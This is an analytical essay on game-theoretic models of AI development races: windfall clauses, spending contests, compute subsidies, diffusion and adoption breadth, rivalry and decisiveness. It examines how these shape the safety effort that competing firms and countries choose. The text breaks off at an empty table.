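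### Which firms would sign a windfall clause?

A firm that signs gives up money, but it also gets a safer race. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause applies only if every competitor signs, so a firm can compare a race where all have signed with one where none has.

The first case is firms that decide whether to sign a windfall clause before anyone knows who will lead. In the main example, with two firms, µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 23%, and each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58. If the firms pledge the entire windfall, they no longer mind who wins, so they take full care and each gets 1 − *e_wc*, where *e_wc* is how bad they consider the donation relative to a disaster. This is at least 0.58 when *e_wc* is no more than about 0.4, so firms would sign even if they considered the donation 40% as bad as a disaster.

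Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they expect less from racing without a clause. With five firms instead of two, the risk is 45%, and a firm expects about 0.33 from the race without a clause. It would sign with an *e_wc* of up to 0.67, which is above its *e* of 0.5, so it would sign even if it preferred a rival's win to the donation. With two firms, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the limit is 0.83. Bova and colleagues still advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, because the negotiations might fail.

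The paper also covers the case where firms already know who is ahead. The same leader, 0.2 ahead with an *e_wc* of 0.4, expects a payoff of 0.25 without a clause. If all firms pledge 83% of the windfall, effective enmity falls to 0.2, which lets the leader take full care and raises its payoff to 0.67. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.53. In general, the best clause for the leader is the smallest pledge that makes full care possible, as long as *e_wc* is no higher than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety effort without a clause. In this example, that limit is 0.8.

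A leader far enough ahead to take full care anyway gains nothing by signing a pledge. Other firms often have more reason to sign once they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to leave later, although the winner might ask for a smaller pledge.

That concerns only what firms want during the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a huge windfall might afterwards have the power to obstruct a lawsuit over its promise. If rivals expect this, they will act as though the gap were as wide as before.

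### Races in which speed costs money

In older economic models of innovation, firms spend money to finish sooner, and there is no risk of disaster. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) describes identical firms that each invest a sum at the start. A firm that invests more is likely to finish sooner, though the date is partly luck, and the first to finish wins a prize worth *V*. Each firm invests until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings, so it invests more when *V* is larger.

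The size of the prize matters here because the researchers and computer chips needed for speed cost the same whatever the prize is. In the safety race, by contrast, a prize ten times as large also makes it ten times as bad to lose a tenth of one's chance of success.

In a simple spending contest, two rivals each spend some money, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, let the loser get a prize too, and found that spending depends on the gap between the two prizes. If rival *i* spends *x* and its opponent spends *y*, another dollar raises *i*'s chance of winning by *y/(x + y)²*. In equilibrium both spend the same amount, so this is 1/(4*x*). Another dollar is worth spending as long as the gap times 1/(4*x*) is more than 1, so each rival spends a quarter of the gap.

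With a prize of 100 for winning and 20 for losing, each rival spends 20. If both prizes grow tenfold, each spends 200. Adding 25 to both prizes keeps the gap at 80, and each rival still spends 20. The same change made competitors in the safety race more careful.

The general version also covers cases closer to AI. If the loser doesn't have to pay its own costs, for example because it borrowed the money and went bankrupt, each rival spends a third of the gap instead of a quarter. Spending falls if the loser benefits from the winner's research. If it gains a dollar for every dollar the winner spent, each rival spends a fifth of the gap, or 16 in the example. Chowdhury and Sheremeta compare this with research in countries that don't protect property rights, where firms are tempted to wait and use one another's work.

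A firm that can raise more money can spend more on speed without spending less on safety. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can make research faster than is best for society, but the harm in such models is mostly waste, because several firms pay for the same discovery. They also found that firms may take too little risk, meaning the risk that a research project fails, not that it is dangerous.

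Prize size can still affect safety by changing the number of competitors. In Loury's model, if research has increasing returns at first, firms keep entering until no profit is left, so a larger prize leaves room for more firms. In the safety race, more competitors usually mean less care, even if *e* is unchanged. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) gives a reason to expect this effect to be limited in AI. In its spending contest, only the most competitive teams take part when the winner takes everything, and Naudé and Dimitri think AGI is too difficult for the number of teams ever to be very large.

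### When speed and safety compete for the same money

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that each firm has a fixed budget, so a firm can go faster only by moving resources away from safety. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk.

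*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy as much compute (computing power) as they like at a given price and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 0. If there is a disaster, everyone suffers a loss. Since the prize is always 1, the model's price of compute is its price relative to the prize. Doubling both the prize and the loss from a disaster therefore has the same effect on firms' behavior as halving the price of compute.

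The effect on safety depends on three exponents, α, β and θ. Performance grows as the compute spent on it raised to the power β. The odds against a disaster grow as the compute spent on safety raised to the power α, but they are divided by performance raised to the power θ. When θ is high, more powerful systems are much harder to make safe.

Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with α and β both equal to 0.5. Suppose a firm's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, and cheaper compute leads it to buy four times as much for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double the odds, but the higher performance divides them by 2 to the power θ. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel and the odds stay at 4 to 1. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%.

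A real firm might also change how it divides its compute. Jensen and colleagues therefore searched by computer for the equilibrium under many settings, and for identical firms they found the same threshold. Cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is less. Raising the stakes for everyone must then have the same effect. They checked only a finite number of cases, so this isn't a strict proof.

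Nobody knows θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest it might be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. The experiment is weak evidence about much more capable systems, which might be harder to control for reasons that didn't arise in 2022.

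A government could also subsidise compute for one firm. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one makes a disaster almost impossible in the model, because rivals practically can't compete and the favoured firm can spend its cheap compute on safety. This holds only if the reward for winning doesn't depend on how powerful the winner's system is. Otherwise, the favoured firm would have a reason to keep pushing performance even without rivals.

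Subsidising the more careful firm is not always best for safety. In one set of cases, Jensen and colleagues made a disaster twice as bad for one firm as for the other. Subsidising the firm with more to lose was often worse for safety than subsidising its rival, because the less cautious rival cut safety further when it fell behind. Subsidising the rival instead reduced the pressure on it to cut safety, and the careful firm gave up less safety in trying to catch up.

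## What happens to safety effort if adoption breadth decides national gains?

If Ding is right that a country gains from AI mainly by using it widely, regardless of who built it first, then enmity is low. In the race-to-the-precipice model, low enmity means more care, and its formulas show how much more.

### From adoption to enmity

Let *V* be everything a country would gain from AI if it finished first and no disaster followed. Let *f*, the first-mover share, be the fraction of *V* that a country gets only by finishing first, which might include monopoly profits on AI services sold abroad or a military lead that lasts until the rival catches up. The rest, (1 − *f*)*V*, comes from adopting AI at home. Suppose for now that both countries adopt it equally well, whoever built it.

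The winner then gets *V* and the loser (1 − *f*)*V*, so the prize gap is *fV*. If a disaster leaves a country worse off by *D* than it is today, enmity is this gap divided by *V + D*:

*e = fV/(V + D)*.

Neither Ding nor Armstrong and colleagues derive this formula. It comes from putting Ding's description of the gains into the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues' model, so it is only as reliable as that model's other assumptions. A close precedent is the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled, in which firms pledge to donate part of the prize if they win. In a winner-takes-all race, diffusion lowers enmity as much as a pledge of a share 1 − *f* of the prize would if firms fully valued the donations, but no contract obliges the winner to keep sharing.

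Since *V/(V + D)* can't be more than 1, *e* can't be more than *f*, however much AI is worth. With *f* = 0.25 and a disaster loss of 100, *e* is 0.125 if *V* is 100, 0.225 if *V* is 900, and just under 0.25 if *V* is 10,000. So a forecast that AI will be worth ten times as much as people thought has a limited effect on caution, as long as the first-mover share stays the same.

Nobody has measured *f*, but a rough calculation shows that the runner-up loses less when the technology crosses borders quickly and transforms each economy slowly. Suppose the gains from AI arrive at an even rate over 40 years, about as long as Ding says past technologies took to have their full effect, and the runner-up gets the technology two years late. It misses two of the 40 years of gains, so *f* is 0.05. If the gains all arrive within ten years, the same delay means missing a fifth of them, and *f* is 0.2.

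AI may be adopted unusually quickly. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute calls it the fastest-adopted technology in human history, with more than 1.2 billion users in under 36 months, as reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But that count includes people who have only asked a chatbot for a recipe, while Ding has in mind changes like reorganising factories, so 40 years may still be the better figure for productivity. The calculation also leaves out anything the leader could do during its two-year lead to stop the other country from ever catching up. People who expect that would put *f* near 1, and they disagree with Ding about what the technology can do.

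### How far the risk falls

If a disaster destroys only the gains from AI, *D* is 0 and *e* equals *f*. With two countries and µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these average risks of disaster. The column for *e* = 1 describes a winner-takes-all race, and the other columns come progressively closer to the world Ding describes.

| What the countries know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 | *e* close to 0 |
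|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 47% | 33% |

In the first row, the danger disappears even if Ding is only partly right and half the value of AI goes to the winner alone. Safety effort there is µ/(*en*), so a country takes full care whenever *e* is no more than µ/*n*, which is 0.5 here. The threshold drops to 0.2 with five countries, and to 0.25 with two countries and µ = 0.5. It is easier to meet when a disaster would be serious. If a disaster harms a country as much as AI would have benefited it, *e* is half of *f*, and two countries with µ = 1 take full care even when the winner takes everything.

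The second row probably describes today's governments better, since AI companies publish test results for the models they release. Here risk falls almost in proportion to *e* (with µ = 1, it is *e* − *e*²/3), and there is no threshold below which it disappears. Risk varies widely between races, though, because the leader's safety effort is its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. When *e* is 0.25, any leader at least 0.25 ahead takes full care, and 56% of races have such a leader. In the other 44%, the average risk is still about 52%, not much below the 67% of a winner-takes-all race, so a lower first-mover share reduces risk mostly by making dangerous races rarer.

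A country that leads by only 0.1 chooses a safety effort of 0.1 if the winner takes everything, 0.4 if *f* is 0.25, and 1 if *f* is 0.1 or less. If the two countries are exactly level, safety effort is 0 for any *f* above 0. Luck makes that result less extreme, but the diffusion view is still least reassuring in a close race.

The values in the third row never reach zero. When each country knows only its own capability and *e* is close to 0, each sets its safety effort almost equal to its capability. A country with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety effort of about 0.8, scores just above zero, and narrowly beats every weaker rival. If it took full care instead, it would score −0.2 and lose to all of them, even a rival with a capability of 0.1 and a safety effort of 0.1. It expects a payoff of about 0.82 if it keeps up and about 0.5, the average safety of whoever wins instead, if it takes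 full care. It hardly cares about the prize and races mainly to keep a weaker, less careful country from winning. That weaker country races for the same reason against countries weaker still.

A higher µ reduces the risk in this case, from 33% to 8% at µ = 2 when *e* is close to 0, because the weakest countries are then less likely to win. But one motive to cut safety doesn't depend on who gets the gains, so spreading them more widely doesn't remove it. Gan similarly distinguishes, for companies, between the pressure from the contest and the danger that each company's speed creates for others. A lower *f* reduces only the pressure from the contest.

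### When one country adopts better than the other

The formula so far assumes that both countries would make equally good use of AI, which is the one thing Ding says great powers don't do. Let *a* be a country's adoption breadth, from 0 to 1, as a share of what full adoption would bring. If it wins, the country gets *fV* + (1 − *f*)*aV*, and if its rival wins it gets only the second part. With *D* = 0,

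*e = f/(f + (1 − f)a)*.

| Adoption breadth (*a*) | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.25 | *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

A country that is bad at adopting AI has more to gain by racing. The gains open to everybody are worth little to it, so the exclusive gains make up a larger share of what it could get. A country that couldn't adopt AI at all would have an *e* of 1 even if *f* were tiny.

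Adoption differs a lot between the two leading AI powers. Campus Technology reported that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI tools, compared with 15.4% of working-age people in China. If gains were proportional to use and the American rate counted as full adoption, China's *a* would be 0.59. With *f* = 0.25, *e* would be 0.25 for the United States and 0.36 for China.

If both countries know who is ahead, an American lead of 0.2 would allow a safety effort of 0.55, and a Chinese lead of the same size would allow 0.8, because the safety effort depends on the runner-up's enmity. The race is therefore safer when the country that is worse at using AI is ahead. A leader also has more room to be careful if its rival's factories and hospitals adopt AI quickly.

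These figures only illustrate the formula. They count people who used an AI tool, which is a poor measure of whether a steel mill has reorganised around it. Coverage is also limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), so the Chinese estimate is more uncertain than most. The value of *e* also depends on what rate counts as full adoption. If it were the United Arab Emirates' rate, 59.4% in the same figures, the American *e* would be 0.43 and the Chinese 0.56.

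The formula assumes that the exclusive part of the gains doesn't depend on how well a country uses AI. That seems right for a new weapon or for profits on AI services sold abroad, but it seems wrong for a two-year head start in productivity, which a country that adopts badly would also waste. If *a* shrinks both parts equally, the country gets *aV* for winning and (1 − *f*)*aV* for losing, so *e* equals *f* again. If a disaster would also destroy something the country already has, a poor adopter is more careful than a good one, because it would gain less from AI and lose as much. Whether poor adopters are dangerous therefore depends on whether the winner's exclusive gains are mostly military and commercial or mostly a head start at home.

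### Would two countries hold back?

*Racing to the Precipice* lets countries choose any level of care. Governments may face a coarser choice, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives two countries only two options, to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all economically relevant work. A racing country has a safety effort of 0.85, so if it wins, it causes a disaster 15% of the time. The paper bases that figure on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing country has a safety effort of 1 and can still win, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to stopping.

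On the paper's scale, where a safe win is worth 1, the winner's advantage *W* corresponds to *f*. A disaster is worth −*C*, where *C* is the harm from losing control and can be more than 1. A country that is ahead is more likely to win but not certain to, and the parameter σ controls how much chance matters.

The paper's appendix gives the exact values of *C* at which each country would stop racing. With σ = 0.1 and two equally capable countries, when *W* = 1, both pausing is an equilibrium if *C* is at least 1.59, meaning a disaster has to be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When *W* = 0.7, *C* only has to be at least 0.81. When *W* is below about 0.39, both pausing is an equilibrium even if *C* is 0.

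These conditions depend on *W* and *C* only through *W*/(1 + *C*), which is *e*. A country whose rival pauses will pause too if *e* is at most 0.193/*P*, where *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause even if its rival races when *e* is at most 0.051/*P*. The next table applies these two tests with *C* = 0, first to countries that are level and then to a leader 0.2 ahead, who wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice.

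| First-mover share (*f*) | Countries level | One country 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.25 | Both race, or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 0.1 | Both pause | Both pause |

So the older model's result still holds in the new set-up, with the countries moving from racing to pausing as the first-mover share falls. But an *f* of 0.5 was low enough for full care when nobody knew anyone's capability, and here it isn't unless the countries also lose something in a disaster. If *C* = 1, *e* is half of *f*, and the outcomes at *f* = 0.5 become those in the row for 0.25.

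That row shows two ways a fairly small prize can still lead to racing. When the countries are level, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side would gain by breaking a promise to pause if it trusted the other to keep it. If Ding is right about the gains, such an agreement is possible, but the two governments still have to reach it. When one country is well ahead, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because it would otherwise almost certainly lose. The laggard wins about 38% of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

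A laggard that is also a poor adopter is even harder to restrain. If *f* is 0.2 and both countries adopt fully, a laggard 0.2 behind has an *e* of 0.2 and pauses. If the laggard adopts only half as well and the leader is unchanged, the laggard's *e* rises to 0.33 and it races.

The paper emphasizes *C* more than *W*. It argues that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing open letters by researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but *C* stands for how a government would weigh a 15% chance of disaster against a rival's victory, which the evidence doesn't show.

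The model also ends when the first country succeeds, which the paper lists as a limitation because a losing country might go on to develop its own superintelligence. This omission matters for the diffusion view, in which second place looks promising because the runner-up goes on to build or adopt the technology itself. The runner-up's version could cause a disaster too. If the leader finishes safely and the runner-up then hurries to follow with a safety effort of 0.85, the world still faces a 15% risk of disaster.

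### Does finishing first speed up adoption?

The formula treats arriving first and adopting widely as separate, but they may be linked. A country with the best AI companies might train more people to use AI and have suppliers nearby, so its industries would adopt sooner. Part of the adoption gains would then go to the winner alone. If the runner-up misses a share *h* of them for this reason, *e* rises from *f* to *f* + *h*(1 − *f*). With *f* = 0.1, *e* rises to 0.28 if *h* = 0.2 and to 0.55 if *h* = 0.5. In the second case, the race is about as dangerous as one in which more than half of all the gains go to the winner.

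So far the country with the strongest AI companies hasn't been the one that uses AI most. The Council on Foreign Relations titled an August 2026 podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1% and Singapore second with 63.4%. The United States was 21st with 31.3%, behind Hungary and Taiwan. Its share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter but its rank didn't change, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update.

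Better AI sped adoption in South Korea, a country that hadn't built it. South Korea's adoption share rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the American company OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. The share reached 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to the software site GitHub in early 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 78% worldwide. Microsoft links the increase to AI models that had become much better at Japanese, and names software as the clearest sign of AI's economic effect so far. In poorer countries, adoption is limited by the supply of electricity, internet connections and digital skills, and winning a race wouldn't provide any of these.

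There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Microsoft estimates use from its own software, adjusts for devices it can't see, and acknowledges that no single measure is perfect. Small, rich countries with good internet access would probably rank high in any ranking of AI use. Every country at the top also depends on AI that others are willing to sell to it. The figures suggest that *h* is small while access stays open, but they don't show what would happen if the leader closed it.

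Some of the money from Korean adoption also goes to OpenAI. Such profits count towards the first-mover share, though the runner-up can earn them too. Microsoft (2026), in its report on the second half of 2025, found strong use of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and surging use in Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing is counting on this, and favours cheap models that users can download and run themselves over having the most powerful one. If a country in second place can sell AI to half the world, *f* is lower than a race for the frontier would suggest.

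### Countries that mind a rival's gains

Everything above assumes that a country cares only about its own gains. Rival governments often care about doing better than each other, and Ding's work is about which great power comes out ahead. Adoption gains that both countries share don't change their ranking.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model rivalry between countries with a coefficient, ψ (psi). A country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. At ψ = 0 the rival's capability doesn't matter, and at ψ = 1 only the difference between the two does. They conclude that each country will reduce its safety work to the lowest workable level, because a country that pauses alone immediately falls behind.

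That conclusion follows quickly because their security formula has no term for a disaster. They defend this by saying that the threat of domination is immediate, while the risk from AI that pursues the wrong goals is in the future. Some governments may think that way. But the race models put both dangers on the same scale, and we can use them to see how *e* changes when a country subtracts ψ times its rival's gains from its own.

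Suppose *V* is 100, *f* is 0.25 and ψ is 0.5, and that both countries adopt fully. The winner gets 100 while its rival gets 75, which it values at 100 − 37.5 = 62.5. The loser gets 75 while its rival gets 100, which it values at 25. A disaster leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. The gap is 37.5 out of 62.5, so *e* is 0.6 instead of 0.25. In general, when *D* = 0,

*e = f(1 + ψ)/(1 − ψ(1 − f))*.

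Like the formula for *f*, this one combines published parts and doesn't appear in either paper. When *f* is 0.25, a ψ of 0.25 gives an *e* of 0.38, and a ψ of 0.75 gives an *e* of 1. In general, *e* reaches 1 when ψ = 1 − *f*. Above that, a country would rather see a disaster than a rival's safe win, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

This is the most serious of the objections, because a moderate amount of rivalry undoes much of the good that diffusion does. In the table of risks for two countries that know both capabilities, increasing *e* from 0.25 to 0.6 raises the risk from 23% to 48%. Two things limit the objection. First, rivalry enlarges a prize gap but can't create one, so if *f* is 0, the same gains reach both countries whoever wins, and *e* stays at 0 for any ψ below 1. Second, a government is unlikely to find a catastrophe easier to bear because its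 rival has suffered one too. If it counts a loss of *D* = 100 in full, *e* in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.23.

Rivalry is worst when adoption is unequal. Suppose one country in the example has an adoption breadth of 0.5. If it wins, it gets 62.5 and its rival gets 75, an outcome it values at 25. If it loses, it gets 37.5 and its rival gets 100, an outcome it values at −12.5. It now prefers a disaster to its rival's safe win, even though it would gain 37.5 from the rival's AI. A country in this position might expect to lose ground to its rival as AI spreads, no matter who builds it first, and would have little reason to be careful.

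Nobody knows how large ψ is between the United States and China. It presumably depends on whether each expects the other to turn economic growth into military strength, which Ding thinks countries can do. Catalini and colleagues apply ψ to AI capability, but if Ding is right, a government worried about its rival's strength would watch the rival's adoption instead. It would then have less reason to rush its laboratories and more reason to speed up adoption in the rest of its economy.

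### A race to adopt

If broad adoption makes a country strong, countries may race to adopt, and the same formulas describe that race. The prize gap is then what the faster adopter gains over the slower one, and safety effort is the care that firms, hospitals and armies take before they let AI systems act. Microsoft already describes a race between the United States and China to promote their national models, and Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, calls diffusion a second race that Washington is missing. Catalini and colleagues show how such a race could reduce care. In their model, firms choose how much to spend on checking what their AI agents do, and a firm that doesn't pay for the damage its agents cause cuts this spending to the lowest feasible level. A government in a hurry to spread AI might be slow to make firms pay. However, a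 race to adopt has no finishing line, so a country that moves slightly faster gains only slightly more, and giving up a little care can't win everything. Accidents are also more likely to be local, such as a failed power grid or a wrong diagnosis, and to leave time to learn from them. If adoption decides national gains, some of the pressure to cut safety therefore moves from a few laboratories to many users of AI, whose harm is less likely to be a single disaster that destroys everyone's gains.

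## Does the result survive luck, hidden capabilities and more competitors?

The risk table for the diffusion view came from formulas in which the best performer always wins. In real research, a team that is slightly behind sometimes finds the right method first. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the 2013 model's scoring, capability minus safety effort, but changed the rule for picking the winner.

### Adding luck to the race

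Two states compete in their model. The chance that a state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead in performance produces a win. At *m* = 0, the states have equal chances of winning whatever their performance. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5, 73% if it is 10 and 98% if it is 40. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model approaches the 2013 one.

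Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology refines an old one and everyone can see how effort turns into progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States spent heavily to build it quickly, and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in between, which must have widened the prize gap, so we can't tell from this example how much of the change came from decisiveness.

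If neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose

*s* = min{1, µ/(2*e*[*F*(µ) − *F*(0)])},

which means full care or the second expression, whichever is smaller. To see what *F* is, imagine that luck adds something to a state's capability or takes something away, usually by more when *m* is low. *F*(*c*) is the chance that the adjusted capability comes out below *c*, so *F*(µ) − *F*(0) is the chance that it stays between 0 and µ. Without luck this chance is 1, and the formula becomes µ/(2*e*), the earlier result for two teams. With luck the chance is smaller and safety is higher, because a small cut in safety changes the winner less often.

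For µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives a 50% risk of disaster without luck. The risk falls to 42% at *m* = 10 and 31% at *m* = 5. When *m* is below about 2.4, the risk is zero and both states take full care, even though each regards losing as no better than a disaster.

### Is it safer if states know how they compare?

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that risk rises with decisiveness, wherever there is any risk, when no state knows any capability, even its own, and when each state knows only its own. When both capabilities are public, they proved only that risk is higher if the better performer is certain to win than if luck decides everything. In their simulations of that case, risk climbs steeply with *m*, then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

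As in the 2013 model, risk is never higher when states know nothing than when each knows only its own capability. Whether public or private knowledge is safer can depend on *m*. With µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

The ranking switches because luck reduces the danger more under public knowledge, where close races are the dangerous ones. Nearly level states can no longer count on a tiny cut in safety to decide the winner, so both quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from weak states. Their scores usually differ more from their rivals' scores, so a little luck hardly changes what they gain by cutting safety.

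This bears on whether laboratories should publish what their systems can do, though the choice may matter less than it seems. If the better performer is certain to win, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% in the same example whether capabilities are public or private, and 20% if no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer for these patterns are suggestive at best. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The private belief in being behind did lead to a rush, as the model predicts, but a larger arsenal is not evidence that the missiles were built carelessly. In the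 opposite case, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two states were close together, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later, after one failed attempt.

### How small does the prize gap have to be?

With luck in the model, both states take full care if the prize gap, *e*, is small enough, whatever they know about each other. If both take full care and one then gives up 0.01 of its safety, its chance of winning rises by less than *m* percent of what it was. Each extra win is worth *e*, while each win it would have had anyway loses 1% of its value. A state therefore can't benefit from cutting safety if *m* × *e* is 1 or less. At *m* = 5, both states take full care in every race if *e* is 0.2 or less.

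Adding luck removes an awkward feature of the 2013 model, in which a third of races still ended in disaster when each country knew only its own capability and hardly cared who won. When luck affects the outcome, even the weakest country sometimes wins with a safe system, so it has a reason to build one, and its stronger rivals have less reason to rush to beat it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are private, safety rises to its maximum as enmity goes to zero.

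The condition becomes harder to meet as races become more decisive. At *m* = 100, it guarantees full care only if *e* is 0.01 or less, meaning the country is almost indifferent to winning.

The case of two evenly matched countries that know they are evenly matched shows how much this matters. Each has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety raises that chance by *m*/4 per unit. Each extra win is worth *es*, while the loss from lower safety falls on the half of races the country would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *mes*/4 = 1/2, so *s* = 2/(*me*), capped at 1. The next table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

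| Decisiveness (*m*) | How often a lead of 0.1 wins | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 40 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 80% |

In this formula, the risk depends on *m* and *e* only through their product. If the prize gap halves while the race becomes twice as decisive, the risk stays the same. In the last row, cutting the gap to a tenth of its largest value lowers the risk only from 98% to 80%.

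In a section on the marginal value of winning, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states developing a new fighter jet or tank rarely take wild risks, even against a bitter rival, because losing does them little harm. The diffusion view implies something close to this for AI. They find that higher enmity never makes a state more careful, however much the states know about each other. In their simulations, when *m* is higher, risk climbs early as enmity rises and then levels off. They conclude that a very decisive race can be "maximally dangerous even when enmity is still low".

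That is accurate for close races, but too strong in general when only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Their example uses µ = 0.72. If the better performer is certain to win and both capabilities are public, the average risk over all possible races is 31% at *e* = 0.25 and 53% at *e* = 0.5, compared with 76% at *e* = 1. So a low prize gap makes races much safer on average, but does little in the close races people usually have in mind when they discuss the United States and China.

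Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a harsher result with a different contest. Each competitor chooses how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger but more likely to cause a catastrophe that hits everybody. A competitor's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of all competitors' strengths raised to the same power, so α corresponds to *m*. Winning is worth π, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1. On the scale of the other models, *e* is π/(1 + π).

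With two competitors and π = 0.1, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and *e* is only 0.09. In Polborn's example, the danger grows in proportion to the freedom a competitor gives its technology. If α is 3, a technology that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 7%. If α is 30, it wins 95% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 42%. These figures are for the safest equilibria, since in this model it is always an equilibrium for everyone to abandon restraint completely. Polborn shows that for any prize gap above zero, however small, this becomes the only equilibrium once α is high enough.

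It also doesn't help much if only one side comes to think that second place is acceptable. In Polborn's model, all competitors end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. The riskiest technology determines the danger to everyone, so a more careful competitor gives up strength without making the world safer. If Washington came to agree with Ding and Beijing didn't, Beijing's view would determine how much care both took. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a milder version of this effect when states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A state that fears it a great deal takes less care against a rival that doesn't than against one that shares its fear.

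The decisiveness of AI development therefore matters as much as how its gains spread, but nobody has measured *m* for AI. It would be higher in a race where progress follows predictably from buying more computer chips than in one that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that states act on what they believe about *m*. Talk of rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous even if progress turned out to be slow.

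### More competitors

Their model covers only two states. In the basic formula, *s* = µ/(*en*), the number of competitors (*n*) matters as much as enmity (*e*, the prize gap), because the two enter only as a product. Halving the prize gap while doubling the number of competitors leaves safety unchanged.

With µ = 1, *e* = 0.8 and two countries, each country chooses a safety effort of 0.63. If people come to expect wider diffusion and *e* falls to 0.4, both countries take full care. If two more countries then join, the product of *e* and the number of countries returns to 1.6, and the danger returns to its original level. The next table adds the two other cases of the 2013 model, in which the better performer always wins.

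| Risk of disaster (µ = 1) | Two countries, *e* = 0.8 | Two countries, *e* = 0.4 | Four countries, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
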